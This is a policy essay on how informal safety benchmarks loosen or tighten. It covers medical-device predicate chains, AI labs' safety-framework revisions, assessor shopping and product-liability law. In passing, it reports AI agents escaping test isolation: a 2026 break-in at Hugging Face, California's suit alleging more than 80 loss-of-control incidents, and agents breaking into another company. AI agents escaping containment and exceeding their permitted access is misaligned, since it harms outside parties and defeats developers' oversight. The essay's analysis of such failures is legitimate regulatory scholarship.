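Shared background is the hardest kind of influence to assess. METR and Apollo Research have both worked closely with the developers they assess, which makes them better informed but might also make them slower to question assumptions that everyone in the field holds. Nobody has measured whether this closeness softens their reports. OpenAI could find out more easily than most developers by having two of its four assessors examine the same model separately and publishing both reports.

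## Do informal benchmarks loosen over time?

An assessor who has approved one product will find it hard to reject another that is only slightly worse. Each lenient decision becomes the reference for the next, and if this ratcheting laxity continues, a benchmark can fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower it.

Informal benchmarks could loosen because assessors judge new products by comparison with old ones, because companies relax their safeguards when rivals do, or because applicants look for the most lenient assessor. All three happen to some extent, but steady loosening seems rarer than one would expect from them. Some benchmarks stay the same for years and then tighten sharply after a major failure.

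### Approval by comparison

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with a still older device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, when Congress first set up a system for regulating devices. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate also determines what safety and effectiveness information the comparison requires.

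The procedure provides decades of evidence on what happens when earlier approvals set the standard for later ones, though it is part of the law and not an informal benchmark.

A hypothetical example shows how a chain of comparisons could loosen a standard. Suppose 4% of patients with an original hip implant need another operation within five years, and reviewers accept any successor whose rate is at most one percentage point above its predecessor's. Each decision looks reasonable, since a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. After five generations, the rate can reach 9%. If reviewers compared every new implant with the original, they would never accept a rate above 5%.

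The real case cited most often is the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the implant's five-year repeat-surgery rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

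Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ancestry of the ASR XL hip back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 versions of the socket part. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the chain goes back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. The ASR XL also combined three features that had appeared separately in earlier devices but never together.

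The study is better evidence that a benchmark failed to rise than that it loosened gradually over the chain of 95 devices. Nobody had ever assessed many of those devices for safety, so there is no series of failure rates to show a decline, and the three hips at the start of the chain were already poor. By 2008, surgeons had long since moved on to other designs, but those three still counted as a legal reference.

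Even a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled could still serve as a predicate, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. In 1990, Congress had told the FDA to set a schedule for moving high-risk devices to full premarket approval, which requires clinical data. As of December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still take the easier route, including metal-on-metal hips. The FDA ended the exception for those hips in 2016.

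It is harder to say whether comparison produces worse devices in general. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of the recalled ones had come through the 510(k) route. But at any given time, a device with full approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to face the most serious kind of recall. The 97% therefore mainly reflects how many devices take the 510(k) route. The higher recall rate among fully approved devices doesn't show that the easier route works well, because devices that need full approval are more dangerous to begin with.

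Makers of medical AI in the US now rely heavily on such chains. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. Their manufacturers named 141 different devices as the main predicate. The FDA had also cleared 137 of these by comparison with earlier devices, and 50 of them contained no machine learning. Fourteen predicates served more than one device, typically about a year and a half after their own clearance. If all generations were that short, a chain could grow by about seven devices in a decade.

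So far, the failures seem to reflect a lack of initial evidence more than a slow decline from one generation to the next. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps*, a study of recalled AI devices, found that recalls were uncommon, came early, and mostly involved products without clinical validation. Many of these devices are too new for a gradual decline to be visible.

The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* would partly address the problem by encouraging manufacturers to choose predicates that have had no design-related recall. The draft is non-binding, and the FDA's guidance agenda lists it as "under construction".

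### "Similarly safe" AI models

The EU has built a similar shortcut into its rules for general-purpose AI. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer skip the independent outside evaluation if it classifies a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also need not publish summaries of its safety documents.

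The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the developer's own, and must have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

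These conditions are stricter than the American ones in one important respect. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer must find another reference or put the new model through the full process, whereas under the American rules a recalled hip implant could still serve as a predicate.

But the Code repeats the compromise of 1976 by accepting models as references partly because they were already on sale. It is also unclear whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, the small permitted gains could add up, as in the hip implant example. The quick benchmarks may not reveal this if every new model scores near the maximum, as with MMLU.

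The shortcut probably matters less for the most advanced models. Developers usually release a new flagship because it can do more than the last one, and such a model shouldn't qualify. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify. Developers seem likely to use the shortcut, since the example framework METR (2025) drafted for them has a heading for it.

### When rivals lower their safeguards

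Developers of frontier AI models also compare themselves with one another. The three that published the earliest safety frameworks have all written that their precautions may depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI introduced the best-known clause on 15 April 2025, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this only if OpenAI concludes that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces it publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

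The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's but still lets it weaken them considerably. If safeguards were scored out of 100, a company at 90 could drop to 41 after a rival released a model at 40. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who saw a race to the bottom speeding up. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause since. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

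Google DeepMind expressed a milder reservation in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 4 February 2025. It wrote that some precautions benefit society much less if only one company takes them, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

Anthropic loosened its policy the most, on 24 February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with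 the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

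| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

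None of these promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and a promise would matter most there. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. It has also made it harder to justify a release on the ground that others are just as dangerous, by requiring a published comparison with its competitors and approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

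The argument from competition is stronger for some risks than for others. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, one company's strict filter prevents little harm. But a company's own AI agents can cause accidents regardless of what other companies do. If four developers each have a 1% chance per year of a serious accident with an agent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 3.9%. A developer that eliminates its own risk lowers that chance by about one percentage point, even if the other three change nothing. The break-ins of 2026 were accidents of this kind, so competitors' weak safeguards are a poor reason for a company to relax control over its own agents.

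### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic lists changes to its policy in the policy itself, so outsiders can check whether the text has loosened step by step. The classification in the last column is a matter of judgment.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interval for full testing goes from three months to six; new threshold for models that advance AI research | Mixed |
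| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unilateral pause promise goes; regular public risk reports and some outside review arrive | Mixed |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold reworded; Anthropic may pause even where no commitment requires it | Mostly clarification |
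| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff must see the full risk report; Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mixed |

The table shows that Anthropic has broadly given up fixed rules about what it must do and taken on more duties to explain what it does, so its commitments haven't steadily loosened. An outsider can quickly check whether Anthropic follows a rule such as "test every three months", but judging the strength of a safety argument takes expertise and access. Anthropic gives serious reasons for the change. It says that the three-month interval had pushed staff into frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

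The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. Anthropic relaxed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. This may be correct, but a company that revises a requirement just before it takes effect can't expect outsiders to take its reason on trust.

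Trust was also the main issue when Anthropic dropped the pause promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. Critics answered that the policy had read as an unconditional promise. Both descriptions of the old text seem fair, which is a problem because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep, even if the company never hid that it could.

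Anthropic's conduct since then has been stricter than its text. In July it narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could have been a way to avoid ever reaching it. Four months later, it declared the threshold met anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stock market filing of 10 November, in which it based the finding on "what we expect from future models". (It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, to have met the threshold, so it isn't obvious which commitments the finding triggers.)

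Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and a pause in general release need not stop training or internal use. Still, anyone who had judged the company only by the wording of its policy would have predicted that it would not pause.

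A benchmark can also loosen without any change to its text. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A developer that keeps the same list of tests but gives its evaluators less time will probably find fewer dangerous abilities, and readers could not detect this by comparing versions of the framework.

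### Finding the most lenient assessor

An applicant that can choose its assessor may face a lower bar even if every assessor is honest and none ever changes its mind. As an invented example, suppose that assessors score products out of 100 and each has its own pass mark. The pass marks are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them lie between 65 and 75.

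| Assessors the applicant can compare | Expected pass mark of the most lenient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 62.3 |

An applicant who can choose among five assessors faces an expected bar of about 64. This is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is where the lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution falls on average.

The calculation assumes that the applicant knows all five pass marks, that learning them costs nothing, that every assessor would give the product the same score, and that all certificates are equally valid. The result doesn't depend much on the applicant knowing the pass marks. A product that scores 66 has a 21% chance of passing with one assessor picked at random, but a 70% chance of passing with at least one of five if the applicant can try them all.

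Agreement among assessors matters more. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 5, the most lenient of five would have an expected pass mark of 67.7. If the standard deviation stayed at 5 but half the variance came from something all five shared, such as a common questionnaire, the expected pass mark would be about 65.9.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed a similar effect in a 2009 model of credit ratings. In their model, each agency estimates a security's quality honestly but with some random error, and the issuer sees the ratings before choosing which to publish. For a simple security the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing. For a complex one the ratings differ more, and the published ratings are too high on average even though no agency is biased. Investors who don't allow for this pay too much. The selection works the same way as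 in the example above, except that the scores vary instead of the pass marks.

Their result suggests that shopping around for a favourable rating is most worthwhile where products are hardest to judge. This is a concern for AI because assessors have no agreed method for evaluating it. Investors can discount a suspiciously good rating, but a patient or job applicant sees at most a CE marking.

Shopping alone lowers the effective bar only once. For it to keep falling, the assessors would also have to respond. If strict assessors lost customers and all of them moved to the level that had won the business, the average pass mark would fall from 70 to about 64. If their pass marks stayed as spread out as before, another round of shopping would bring the effective bar to about 58. That is the worst case, and there is no good evidence that it has happened among notified bodies. The eight reviewers'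 disagreement about a gas pump shows that their requirements vary, and the reporters with the fake hip showed that an applicant can sound out several bodies cheaply. Neither exercise followed the same bodies over time.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also makes shopping between notified bodies harder than in the example. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. Early informal conversations with notified bodies are harder to police than formal applications.

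A shortage of assessors probably limits shopping around more than any rule does. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025) surveyed every notified body designated under the new device laws. By the end of October 2024, the 50 bodies for medical devices had received 28,512 applications and issued about 10,800 certificates. A manufacturer with an expiring certificate and a long queue ahead of it may have to take whichever body has room.

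The same survey counted 421 refusals, about 1.5% of applications. A dissatisfied notified body usually asks for more evidence before refusing, so the low refusal rate is only a weak sign of leniency.

### How European device law became stricter

The clearest tightening in medical devices came from legislators. After the scandals over PIP's breast implants and DePuy's hip implants, the EU replaced its old directives with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers had often avoided clinical studies by claiming that their device was equivalent to one already on sale, much as in the American procedure. The regulation made such claims much harder. To claim equivalence to a competitor's device, the maker of a high-risk implant now needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors will sign one.

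Kearney and McDermott (2023), in *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation*, surveyed 68 specialists, each from a different manufacturer. Half of those at makers of high-risk devices, and 60% of those whose riskiest products were medium-risk, said they would run new clinical investigations for devices already on the market. These answers describe plans, and companies that object to a law may exaggerate what it costs them. But the existing evidence had been enough to certify these devices before, so many manufacturers evidently believed that the requirements for clinical evidence had become stricter.

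They were less sure how far requirements had risen. Their biggest difficulty was working out how much data was enough, and they reported that notified bodies asked for different things. So the law raised requirements overall, but assessors still differed enough to make shopping around worthwhile.

### Competition can also raise the bar

Informal benchmarks sometimes tighten without a new law. The smartcard industry's attack ratings are the best example, because its experts add new attacks to the tests as researchers develop them. The notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI is more typical, because its writers made it stricter on security but weaker on informing users.

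Google DeepMind tightened its rules in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version added a lower set of thresholds, so the company starts assessing and reducing some risks before they become critical. It also raised the security requirement for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders. Anthropic had removed part of that protection from its own standard a year earlier. The two companies moved in opposite directions under much the same competition, so competition can't fully explain the changes.

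In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that competition can also raise companies' standards. When Anthropic hires someone, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

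Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators into their companies in late 2026. OpenAI announced its agreements about a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account. But the White House had advocated similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. Amodei also has a stake in the theory, because it is Anthropic's justification for building frontier models at all.

There is firmer evidence that a company will sometimes meet a public target it could have let slip. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is evidence of effort more than of adequacy.

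### What pushes a benchmark up or down

Benchmarks seem to tighten when outsiders can see a failure and trace it to a particular product. Australia's joint registry made this possible for hip implants because it records which implant each patient received and whether surgeons later replaced it. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the ASR's high failure rate was visible there after nine months. A researcher who breaks into a smartcard can demonstrate the attack to its maker. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the victim was certain to notice. In each case, the people who had approved the product or run the test could no longer argue that their methods were good enough.

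Software for screening job applicants has no such registry. The employer never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so a vendor could lower its standard a little with every version without anyone outside the company noticing. If standards gradually loosen like this under the AI Act, it will probably be in uses like this one, where the provider also assesses its own product.

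For products that need a notified body, the risk of lenient assessments is likely to come later. The first bodies designated under the AI Act will probably have more work than they can handle, so they will have no reason to compete for customers by being lenient. In medical devices, the number of bodies designated under the new laws rose from 39 in early 2023 to 51 in November 2024, while manufacturers were still rushing to replace their old certificates. Once that rush ends, these bodies will have to look for customers.

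## Does following common practice protect a company in court?

Following common practice helps a company in court but does not guarantee a win. After a product has caused harm, judges can decide that a whole industry's precautions were too weak, even if every assessor had accepted them. The classic US statement of this power comes from a case about two tugboats without working radios.

### The tugs without radios

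In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and each tug lost a barge, though the crews survived.

The US government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had gone into the Breakwater on 8 March, and three of their masters testified that they had heard radio reports of worsening weather. The owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had supplied no radios, and the sets the two tugs' masters had brought themselves did not work properly.

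In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held the tugs' owner liable for falling below common practice, because radios were almost universal on such vessels. One witness had put the share at 90%.

Whether a court finds a practice common can depend on what it counts. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe, found a custom of carrying radios by counting the tugs that had one on board. On appeal, Hand (1932) upheld the result but counted the owners who provided radios. He found no general custom, because only one company equipped its tugs with them and the others left the matter to their crews.

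Hand held that the lack of a custom did not excuse the owner. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it was the only way a slow tug with a long tow could get warning of distant weather. Hand wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests", because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In his view, some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does.

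This famous passage went further than the case required. Some tugs already had radios, so the court only had to side with the more careful owners. That is easier than condemning a practice everyone follows, because the careful companies have already shown that the precaution works and is affordable.

### Custom as evidence

American courts still quote Hand's rule. Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper*, a list of later citations, includes an Ohio case about a train derailment and a New York case about a trucker who received temperature instructions for a cargo. The trucker's own expert conceded that a trucker could not ignore such instructions just because they were missing from the shipping document.

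Custom can also help the injured person. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, a jury had awarded $240,000 to Vincent Trimarco, who was injured when a glass bathtub door shattered. He had presented evidence that landlords commonly used safety glass. New York's highest court accepted that such evidence can support a finding of negligence, but the jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable.

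Judges are reluctant to override custom. One later judgment, excerpted by vLex, limits such rulings to cases where technological developments have made the custom negligent. In medical malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally deferred to custom even more, letting the profession's customary practice set the standard for doctors.

A developer of AI models could therefore argue in an American court that its tests matched those of its rivals, and the court would take this seriously. The other side could respond by pointing to a single competitor that tested more thoroughly. An informal benchmark is probably weaker evidence than a formal standard, because fewer people have examined it and the developer may have helped write it.

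### A standard does not settle who pays

In Europe, even a harmonised standard gives limited protection against a civil claim, as an Irish case over a cracked building showed. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre with stone fill from Irish Asphalt. The repairs cost €1.6 million (EU Law Radar, *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*). The Irish High Court accepted that the fill had expanded with moisture, a process called pyrite heave (Keating Chambers, *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt*, 2014).

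*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) arose from a dispute between two companies over fill. A harmonised standard covered this kind of fill, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the standard mattered. The Court of Justice held that it may interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It also held that the presumption that comes with a standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided under sales law whether the fill was fit for its purpose.

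The presumption therefore makes it easier to bring a product to market, but it does not determine who must pay damages if the product fails. A company that has followed only an informal benchmark does not get the presumption.

The first answer also provides little oversight during a standards gap. The notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI is not EU law, so the Court of Justice could probably address it only indirectly, by interpreting the Medical Device Regulation. But the Court could probably rule on the smartcard industry's attack ratings, because the Commission has listed them in a regulation.

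### What a notified body owes to patients

When a manufacturer goes bankrupt, injured people may seek compensation from the assessor. Elisabeth Schmitt had breast implants made by PIP, a French company that secretly used industrial silicone. She sued PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, she argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

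The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that, under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It did have to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), records the ruling, and Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* summarises it.

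This rule has a weakness, because a notified body that checks very little will rarely find such evidence. A fraud as thorough as PIP's could leave the body with no duty to investigate.

The ruling did help patients by recognising that the notified body's role is to protect end users, but it left each member state to decide whether patients can claim damages (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in a 2020 case brought by a health insurer it accepted that a notified body can be liable under German tort law. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

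A patient's chance of compensation from the assessor therefore depends on the country and on what the assessor knew. A case would be harder if a notified body had accepted weak evidence about an AI device and the manufacturer had committed no fraud, because the court would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

### The new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software if the developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

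The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

If the claimant shows that a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product is defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut this. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product is safe. It is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. That defence would rarely help a company that followed a voluntary standard, and an informal benchmark is not a legal requirement.

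A standards gap makes the presumption harder for claimants to use. Suppose medical software misses a patient's tumour. The patient could point to the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, but would have to show what level was appropriate. That requirement does not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so until then the patient would need to show a breach of the medical device rules. Some duties are easier to check. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation.

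Other provisions help claimants who lack information about how the product works. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. These rules could reveal test results that notified bodies and manufacturers have kept confidential.

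The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects would have to use other laws. The directive also does not list notified bodies as liable parties, so patients who sue them still depend on national law.

### A defect that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the recitals, this means the "most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

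This test differs from accepted practice because it depends on what people could have found out, even if few acted on it. It resembles the top level of the German scale, the state of science and technology. It also leaves out cost, which was central to Hand's reasoning about radios.

Suppose a program for finding tumours performs badly on images from one make of scanner, and a patient is harmed. The table shows how a company that ran the same checks as its competitors would probably fare under each of the three tests.

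| What was known about the fault | Accepted practice | Negligence under *Hooper* | Development risk defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have discovered it | Met | Company probably wins | Available |
| A published study described it, and a cheap test would reveal it, but few companies run the test | Met | Company probably loses | Unavailable |
| A published study described it, but only a very expensive test would reveal it, and nobody runs the test | Met | Company may well win | Unavailable |

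A company without the defence does not automatically lose. The patient must still prove that the program was defective, and no program finds every tumour. The directive also prevents a court from finding a product defective merely because a better one exists.

For software, the defence can depend on knowledge that emerges after the sale, because the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control. If the study of the scanner came out a year after the hospital bought the program, the company may lose the defence unless it acts on the findings.

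Member states may also keep existing national rules that remove the defence, or introduce new ones for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it. In those cases, a company may have to pay even if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

### California against OpenAI

The first major case about the testing of frontier AI models began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, one of that year's failures to keep AI tests isolated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in a "flawed and exploitable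 testing environment", ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

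In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. By 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) added only Bonta's own comments. No ruling is known so far, and the allegations remain unproven.

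OpenAI made the remark about other labs to the press and may argue differently in court. As a defence, the remark would resemble the tug owner's, and Hand's answer that a whole industry can be careless would apply. The remark is a better argument against singling out one company than against the claim that its precautions were inadequate.

California, however, sued under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that the community shares, rather than for negligence. The court can decide whether OpenAI misled people by comparing the company's promises with its conduct, without ruling on how well a developer must isolate a test. The nuisance claim is more likely to require the court to judge the precautions themselves. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI does include negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI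 and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The penalties may matter less than a court order. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement to a user as one. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, and other developers could learn from such an order what a court expects of them.

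### How well can courts set standards?

Courts have some advantages over assessors. Litigants can't choose a lenient judge as easily as a manufacturer can choose a lenient notified body, and judges usually give their reasons in public. The Product Liability Directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments, and the European Commission will keep a database of them. Manufacturers have no similar record of what notified bodies accept.

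But judgments come years after the events they concern. Hand ruled more than four years after the storm. James Elliott built its youth centre in 2005, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2016. The Paris judgment on TÜV came eleven years after the discovery of PIP's fraud. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so a court may rule on a testing method that nobody uses any more. The prospect of damages can still make companies more careful beforehand, but only if they can roughly predict what a court will require.

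A judgment also covers only the dispute before the court. Hand decided that two tugs needed working radios and had no reason to specify their range or how often to test them. A ruling that OpenAI's isolation was inadequate could leave other developers unsure what would be adequate. Companies may settle, which ends the case without a public finding. Many harms never reach a judge, especially if the victims don't know that software was involved.

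Hindsight also makes the precaution that would have prevented an accident look obvious, even though the company may have had to choose among fifty plausible ones. A court that considers only the missing precaution can easily underestimate how hard the choice was.

Finally, judges depend on experts to tell them what was possible. Hand had unusually good evidence, because the masters of other tugs had faced the same weather on the same day, before there was a lawsuit. In most cases the parties hire experts after the event. The people who know most about testing frontier AI models work for the developers or for evaluators who need the developers' cooperation, so an expert may share the assumptions that the court is supposed to examine. California could look for witnesses in ordinary cybersecurity, where specialists have long isolated dangerous software. They would know how to build a secure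 test network, but perhaps not how hundreds of cooperating AI agents might escape it.

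## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

European legislators and regulators have tried most of their remedies on medical devices, largely since the PIP scandal, and the AI Act now includes several of them. Few have been tested as well as the new audit rules in Gujarat, so judgments about most of them depend on surveys, official reports and the arguments of interested parties.

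Each remedy addresses some of the three worries (capture, inconsistency and laxity) and has its own cost.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | Inconsistency, and capture of standards committees | Officials need scarce expertise; companies may have to adapt again when a standard arrives |
| Joint assessments of notified bodies by several authorities | Laxity | Fewer bodies and longer queues |
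| Coordination groups of assessors | Inconsistency | Assessors whom manufacturers pay settle the requirements among themselves |
| Peer review between authorities | Laxity, and inconsistency between countries | Staff time; authorities may go easy on one another |
| Official endorsement that expires | Laxity | A new gap if nobody renews the text in time |
| Publication of decisions | Inconsistency and laxity | Loss of trade secrets; companies can cite lenient decisions |
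| Central assignment or payment of assessors | Capture and assessor shopping | Administration, and poor matches between assessor and product |
| A single EU device agency | Inconsistency | Money, a difficult legal basis, and mistakes that affect everyone |
| Graded audits of AI developers | Capture through control of information | Auditors need deep access to company secrets |

### When the Commission writes the requirements

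A common specification can set numerical thresholds that leave notified bodies little room to disagree, whereas their questionnaire for medical AI sets none. The EU's specifications for the highest-risk diagnostic tests, adopted in 2022, require a test that screens blood for HIV to detect the main type of the virus in every one of at least 400 positive samples. The test must also give a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of at least 5,000 ordinary donors.

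HIV tests suit this method because each sample has a right answer and everyone uses the test for the same purpose, which is not true of hiring software.

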